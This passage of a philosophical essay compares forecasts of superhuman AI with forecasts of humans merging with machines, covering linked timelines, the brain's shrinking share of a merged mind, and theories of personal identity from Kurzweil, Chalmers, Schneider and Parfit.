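Delaying superhuman AI could also let people merge first, but only if the agreement allowed AI to keep speeding up neuroscience. Rodriguez and Cox say that economic growth would still be extremely fast during the slowdown, which suggests that AI short of superhuman would already be doing a great deal of research. If it tripled the pace of brain research from 2030 to 2040, researchers would have done 34 of the 100 years of work by the time superhuman AI arrived. The remaining 66 would take 6.6 years at ten times the present pace, and merger would come in about 2047. If the pace rose tenfold in 2030,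 merger would come just before superhuman AI arrived in 2040.

The agreement might not allow that. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that brain-computer interfaces could let a religious believer make his own beliefs much harder to change, or alter his children's beliefs. A government that wanted to keep everything reversible would have good reason to restrict implants capable of this. Those restrictions could delay merger, even though the same caution had protected the choice to merge.

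### Brain research that speeds up AI

Brain research can also influence AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried that research on brain emulation might first produce neuromorphic AI, which he thought could be more dangerous than a faithful emulation. A partial understanding of how the cortex learns could be enough to build neuromorphic AI.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) likewise allows that other designs based on the brain might arrive well before detailed emulations. Scientists have only recently begun to simulate a roundworm's whole brain, and the results are imperfect and cover only some of its behavior. Such work could yield useful ideas for AI long before anyone can emulate a mouse.

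Some researchers want to strengthen this influence. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) lays out a research program for bringing findings from neuroscience into AI, much of it concerning robots that act in the physical world. It recommends that people who study how animals move work closely with roboticists, so that findings about animals improve the robots and work on the robots leads to better questions about animals.

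So far, brain research seems to have sped up AI much less than Bostrom feared. AI has advanced quickly without a working model of the brain, and if superhuman AI arrives in the early 2030s, a program with goals five to ten years away will contribute little to it. Brain research could matter more if current methods stall and developers turn to the brain for new ideas. In that case, a company that hurried brain research so that people could merge with machines before AI surpassed them might also hasten superhuman AI. That effect would come mostly from research on how the brain learns and reasons, and much less from work on safer electrodes.

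Brain research can also change both forecasts without changing either technology. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century, partly by estimating the brain's processing power and asking when computers would match it. If the brain computes far more than he estimated, a forecaster using this method should expect both AI and emulation later.

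### Separate events with linked dates

In the lag model, the link between the two dates depends on k, the factor by which superhuman AI speeds up brain research. If there is no speedup, merger comes in 2126 whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2080. If research goes ten times faster than now, each year's delay in AI delays merger by about eleven months. If trials are the limit, each year's delay in AI delays merger by a full year. A change in the forecast date for superhuman AI should therefore usually change the date for merger too, even though the two events have different definitions.

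The link may be weaker if AI falls short of expectations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that progress and stagnation in deep learning, the method behind current AI, may not have equal and opposite effects on brain emulation. If deep learning stalled, scientists could still scan and model brains at their own pace.

Treating the forecasts as independent can produce large errors. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that superhuman AI arrives in 2030 and leads to merger in 2040, and a 50 percent chance that AI stalls for the rest of the century and merger comes in 2126. Each event then has a 50 percent chance of happening by 2045. Multiplying those chances gives a 25 percent chance that both happen by then, but the correct figure is 50 percent. If superhuman AI always prevented merger, the chance of both happening would be zero.

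## Whether a merged mind differs from a machine mind

Even if humans merge with machines years after superhuman AI arrives, the two events could produce the same kind of mind. Kurzweil expects merging to multiply people's intelligence a millionfold by 2045. If the brain's capacity stayed fixed, it would then supply about a millionth of a merged person's computing power, and it is hard to say how that person would differ from a superhuman machine with a small biological attachment.

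### A millionth of the mind

If the machine part of a mind starts out equal to the biological part and then doubles n times, the biological share of the whole is

1 / (1 + 2^n)

If the machine part of a merged mind starts equal to the biological part and keeps doubling while the biological part stays fixed, the biological share falls from a half to about a thousandth after ten doublings and about a millionth after twenty. Twenty doublings take twenty years at one a year, the minimum rate Kurzweil gave in 2005 for machine intelligence inside the brain, and about 27 years at one every sixteen months.

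These numbers suggest an argument that merger on this scale hardly differs from the arrival of superhuman machines:

1. The brain supplies about a millionth of the merged mind's computing.
2. A part's share of the computing measures how much it contributes to the mind's thinking.
3. So the machine part does nearly all of the thinking, and would far surpass any human without the brain's help.
4. So nobody can merge on this scale until superhuman machine intelligence is possible.
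5. The merger therefore adds only one thing to the arrival of superhuman machines, which is that a person may survive as part of one.

Kurzweil comes close to saying that a merged mind and a machine mind are the same. He wrote in 2005 that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will grow out of a civilization that already combines people and machines. According to MIT SHASS, he said in a 2025 lecture that people and technology would become "one and the same". But if every machine that descends from human design counts as human, so does a superhuman computer with no link to anyone's brain. The forecast of merger would then come true as soon as the forecast of superhuman machines did.

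Chalmers goes further than Kurzweil. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), excerpted from his 2010 paper, he says that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely".

### Can a small part be in charge?

The second step of the argument is the weakest. Choosing a goal takes far less computing than achieving it. Picking one plan out of a million takes about 20 bits, which a person could convey in two seconds at Zheng and Meister's rate of ten bits per second. If a merged woman's brain chose a cure for malaria over a proof in number theory, that choice would determine what her machine part did for months. Vinge proposed a similar arrangement in 1993, "composite systems that rely on biological life for guidance".

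But a much faster partner would be hard to guide. Kurzweil says that signals in machines travel at least three million times as fast as signals in the brain. If the woman's machine part also thought three million times as fast, it would do 35 days' worth of thinking in every second she spent deciding. It would have to either wait for her most of the time or settle most questions by predicting what she would want. It would also draw up the million plans, so it could largely control the outcome by choosing which plans to leave out. Zohny and his co-authors, who study the ethics of linking two people's brains, list psychological domination as a possible harm. That danger seems greater when one partner has a million times the capacity of the other.

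The biological parts of a merged mind can also limit the rest of it. In *Should You Merge With A.I.?* (2019), a newspaper article written as if from the future about a clinic that sells brain chips, the philosopher Susan Schneider notes that working memory and attention handle only about four chunks of information at a time. Neuroscientists suspect that both are part of the basis of consciousness. If chips can't be conscious, a person who wants to stay conscious has to keep these slow systems, which would limit how much she could take in from the faster parts of her mind.

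A part's share of the computing is therefore a poor measure of its influence. A merged mind could really differ from a machine mind, but a millionfold merger couldn't come before superhuman machine intelligence. Suppose engineers disconnected the woman's brain and let someone else type in the goals. If the machine part still found the malaria cure faster than any team of humans could, it was already a superhuman machine.

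The fourth step would fail if the machine part depended on skills that only her brain had, as an enormous computer that did only arithmetic would. Kurzweil can't appeal to such a case because he expects human-level AI before the merger. The argument doesn't apply to smaller mergers, such as a prosthesis that doubled someone's working memory. That would not require superhuman machines, since her brain would still do much of the thinking.

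### Kurzweil's two thought experiments

If a person could direct the machine just as well by typing, merging with it adds something only if its thinking becomes hers. Merging also raises the question of whether she would still exist afterward, a question about personal identity to which Kurzweil has given two different answers.

Kurzweil (2012), in *This is your brain on neural implants*, imagines that someone scans your brain while you sleep and builds a copy, "You 2", in a more durable body. You 2 has all your memories and is delighted with the new body. Your friends are content with You 2 as well, so someone asks you whether they can dispose of your old body. You would presumably refuse. Kurzweil concludes that You 2 is conscious but someone else.

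Kurzweil then imagines that surgeons replace a small part of your brain with a device, as they already do for some patients with Parkinson's disease. Your memory improves, and you are still you. You have more operations until the surgeons have replaced every part. There were never two of you, so he thinks you have survived. Yet he admits that you are now "entirely equivalent" to You 2.

To explain why you survive in one case and not in the other, he points out that the body constantly replaces its own material. He says that even neurons, which last for years, exchange their molecules within a month. (This is an exaggeration, since neurons keep largely the same DNA for life.) A pattern persists through these changes, like the shape water makes as it flows past rocks in a stream.

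Ten years earlier, he had used the same facts to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Who am I?* (2002), he reasoned that copying him and then destroying the original would be the end of him. Gradual replacement has the same result, a new Kurzweil and no old one, so it "also means the end of me". But natural replacement is constant, so he wondered whether someone else was taking his place from moment to moment, and left the question open.

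Natural turnover is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because it replaces molecules with others of the same kind, whereas a surgeon would replace neurons with silicon. The difference is irrelevant if only the pattern matters, but that is what Kurzweil needs to show.

### One percent a month

Chalmers asks separately whether a person with a fully artificial brain would be conscious and whether she would still be the same person. Kurzweil tends to treat these as one question.

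For the first question, Chalmers supposes that each new component does exactly what the old one did, so the person's behavior never changes. Her consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade, or stay as it was. For it to vanish suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or something even smaller, would have to extinguish it, which seems extremely unlikely. If it faded, at some point she would see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious person could be so badly wrong about her own experience, so he concludes that her consciousness most likely stays as it was.

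*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents the argument as a common challenge to theories in which the mind is not physical. The argument depends on the assumption that a device can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, which Chalmers acknowledges might be false.

The argument's other limitation matters more for merger. Chips that exactly duplicate neurons leave a person no more intelligent than before. To make her superhuman, engineers would have to change how her mind works, which would also change her behavior, and the argument would then no longer apply. Chalmers thinks she would probably survive even a complete redesign if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity throughout, but he gives much less argument for this.

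On the second question, he imagines that surgeons replace one percent of a man named Dave's brain every month for 100 months. Let Dave_n be the man after n months. The argument is short:

1. For every n below 100, Dave_n+1 is the same person as Dave_n.
2. If so, Dave_100 is the same person as Dave.
3. So Dave_100 is Dave.

Someone who denies the first premise has to say that one percent of a brain can make the difference between life and death. If the surgeons worked one neuron at a time, a single neuron would have to make that difference, even though people lose neurons every day.

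Chalmers then shortens the process from months to hours, minutes and seconds. No particular speed seems to be the point at which Dave would stop surviving, so perhaps he would survive even if surgeons replaced his whole brain at once. But there is an equally simple argument against this. If a computer received a copy of Dave's mind while Dave walked away unharmed, the copy would not be Dave, and destroying Dave's body afterward would hardly turn the copy into him.

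Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement, but he would hesitate before accepting instant replacement. He cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 38 percent thought or leaned toward thinking that a person would survive teletransportation, where a machine destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Another 31 percent thought the person would die.

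### Schneider's objections

Schneider thinks a person who merges with AI could die without anyone noticing, including the person who replaces them. Her first reason is that nobody knows whether microchips can be conscious. If they can't, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would leave a "zombie", which behaves like the original person but experiences nothing. Chalmers's argument makes this less likely, but only for chips that copy neurons exactly.

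Her second reason is that Kurzweil's theory of the self fails when copies are possible. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, calls this theory patternism. She illustrates the problem with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a dying man, Jake, pays a company to scan his brain and transfer his mind to an android. He expects to wake up in the android, but after the scan he is still in his dying body, while the android has begun to live his life. Both have Jake's pattern, but they are two people, so having the pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake.

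She considers adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. The man in the tube meets it and the android doesn't. She says the requirement would rule out surviving by any kind of uploading.

This argument rules out the scan but not gradual replacement inside the skull, because a woman who goes home after each operation follows an ordinary path through space. Schneider needs a different argument against gradual replacement. She could hold that a person is essentially her biological brain, or that too many changes to memory and personality break the continuity that makes someone who she is. Neither view gives a clear limit on how much can be replaced. Schneider told TNW (2019) that a few chips "wouldn't have a dire impact", but that a line at 15 percent replacement would be as arbitrary as one at 75 percent.

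Schneider also argues that the mind can't be a program, because programs are abstract, like equations, while minds exist in time and cause things to happen. This seems right, but Kurzweil can reply that he means a program running on a particular machine, which is as concrete as a brain.

### A second woman made from the removed parts

The difficulties grow if the surgeons keep the tissue they remove. Suppose they replace one percent of Ruth's brain each month with chips that do the same work, and store the tissue alive. After 100 months she has a silicon brain. The surgeons then assemble the hundred pieces in a new body, and a second woman wakes up believing she is Ruth. Call the two women Silicon Ruth and Tissue Ruth.

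Tissue Ruth has all of the original neurons, but she isn't a perfect copy of Ruth at any age. The first piece left Ruth's head more than eight years before the last, so Tissue Ruth's memories of those years would be patchy, while Silicon Ruth remembers them clearly.

A continuous path doesn't settle which of them is Ruth, because Silicon Ruth has one and so does every piece of tissue in Tissue Ruth's head. Chalmers's reasoning implies that Silicon Ruth is Ruth, but similar reasoning implies that Tissue Ruth is. If surgeons took out one piece of a brain and later put it back, the patient would still be the same person. It is hard to believe that two pieces would make a difference, or three, and so on up to a hundred. Silicon Ruth and Tissue Ruth can't both be Ruth, because they are two different people who could be in different cities. So one of these arguments must fail at some step, although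 no single step looks like it could fail.

| What survival requires | Is Silicon Ruth the survivor? | Is Tissue Ruth the survivor? |
|---|---|---|
| The original brain tissue | No | Yes, if Ruth can survive having her brain in pieces |
| An unbroken stream of consciousness | Yes, if chips can be conscious | No |
| Being Ruth's closest successor | Yes, at least until the other woman exists | Unclear |
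| Strong psychological connections | Yes | Yes, though less fully |

In the third row, whether Silicon Ruth is Ruth may depend on whether the surgeons threw the tissue away. Chalmers notes that some people can't accept that their survival could depend on something so external to them. The second row fits his own view best, because he regards continuity of consciousness as an extremely strong basis for saying that a person continues, and Silicon Ruth, unlike the stored tissue, was awake for most of the eight years.

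### Parfit's reply

The philosopher Derek Parfit would have said that it doesn't much matter which woman is Ruth. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined surgeons putting the two hemispheres of a person's brain into separate bodies. The two resulting people are not identical to each other, so neither can be identical to the original. Yet it would be odd to call this as bad as death, since either half alone would have been enough for the person to survive. As Chalmers explains, Parfit concluded that what matters is a relation he called R, which the original person can have to both. *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) summarizes R as the preservation of psychological connections.

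Such connections come in degrees and weaken with time. In a standard example, which appears in lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, an old general remembers his days as a young officer. As an officer, he remembered being flogged at school, but he has since forgotten it. A chain of memories still joins the general to the boy he was. If a woman merging with a machine kept 95 percent of her direct connections each year, she would have about 36 percent after twenty years and 8 percent after fifty, but the chain would be unbroken.

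Merger could also add a great deal to a mind while removing nothing. Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling a vastly larger mind could have with "the soul that it was originally", even though it would contain everything the original had been. The original woman survives completely if survival depends on how much of her remains, but she hardly survives if it depends on how much the later mind resembles her, because her forty years of ordinary memories are a tiny fraction of what it knows.

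*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people who want to merge with machines must see a person as a psychological or physical pattern to think that uploading or a brain prosthesis could preserve them. But they usually want to merge because they care about their own survival, and Parfit argued that personal survival matters only if identity is something more than a pattern. The view that lets them expect to survive merging therefore removes their usual reason to want it. This dilemma seems too strong, because a woman who accepts Parfit's view may still want someone with her memories and projects to carry on, for the same reason that she wants to wake up tomorrow. She would have less reason to insist on merging, though, if she could leave her projects to a capable successor.

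*Eigenism* (2026) applies a graded view of identity to AI and distinguishes updates that are "genuine merges" from those that are replacements. On this view, an upgrade that wipes an AI's long-term memory or overwrites its character destroys the AI and replaces it with something else. The same test would be useful for people, because it depends on what an upgrade preserves and not on how much silicon it adds. But *Eigenism* also holds that deleting one of two copies does little harm just after they separate, when neither has many experiences of its own. Applied to Kurzweil's story, this has the uncomfortable consequence that disposing of you on the morning You 2 wakes up would be a minor matter.

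### Adding to a brain without replacing it

Kurzweil's layers of neocortex in the cloud would not remove any neurons, so they avoid most of these problems at first. The woman's brain is intact, and she is alive under nearly every theory. The question is whether the new layers belong to her. *Surviving Cognitive Hybridization* discusses what has to persist when an AI connected to someone's brain helps retrieve her memories and make her decisions. An interface that supplied a convincing memory of something she had never experienced would enlarge her mind without connecting her to her own past.

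The hardware may matter as well. *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* uses the word "enbrainment" for the degree to which a mind runs on dedicated, lasting hardware. Brains have a lot of it, while current AI runs on general-purpose processors and keeps its working data in memory only briefly. The paper argues that this difference matters if identity depends on a continuous physical basis. If it does, a chip in the skull could become part of a person more easily than processors that also serve thousands of other customers. This complicates Kurzweil's forecast of a merger, because he expects most of people's thinking to end up in the cloud.

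The problem of replacement returns when the brain dies. By then the brain might supply only a millionth of the system's computing, so its death would barely affect the system's abilities, and the machine part could keep using the woman's name. If she was essentially her brain, she is dead and the merger has ended, but if she was her memories and character, and the machine holds those too, she has lost very little.

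### If the person does not survive

Suppose that by 2080 everyone who wanted to merge has a fully artificial, superhuman mind. If these people survived the process, humans have merged with machines and both forecasts have come true. If they did not, machines have replaced them one at a time, and only the forecast of superhuman machines has come true. Hanson's emulations also raise the question of whether the original person survives.

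It would be hard to tell which had happened, because Silicon Ruth would say she was Ruth either way. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains, they will find the idea that the process kills anyone faintly ridiculous. That prediction is probably right, but their belief would be weak evidence of survival, since the friends would behave the same if Schneider's fears were correct.

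The answer would also affect how people describe the outcome for humanity. Sauchelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks who "we" are when philosophers warn that AI may kill us all. He argues that if some AIs could be some of us, a future in which only superintelligent AIs survive might not always count as our extinction. The same future could be a successful merger or the end of the human race, depending on which theory of personal identity is true.

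None of this affects the date when the technology arrives. A forecaster could predict the first year in which someone's brain is more than half artificial while her memory and character remain largely unchanged. Others could check that prediction without agreeing about whether she survived.
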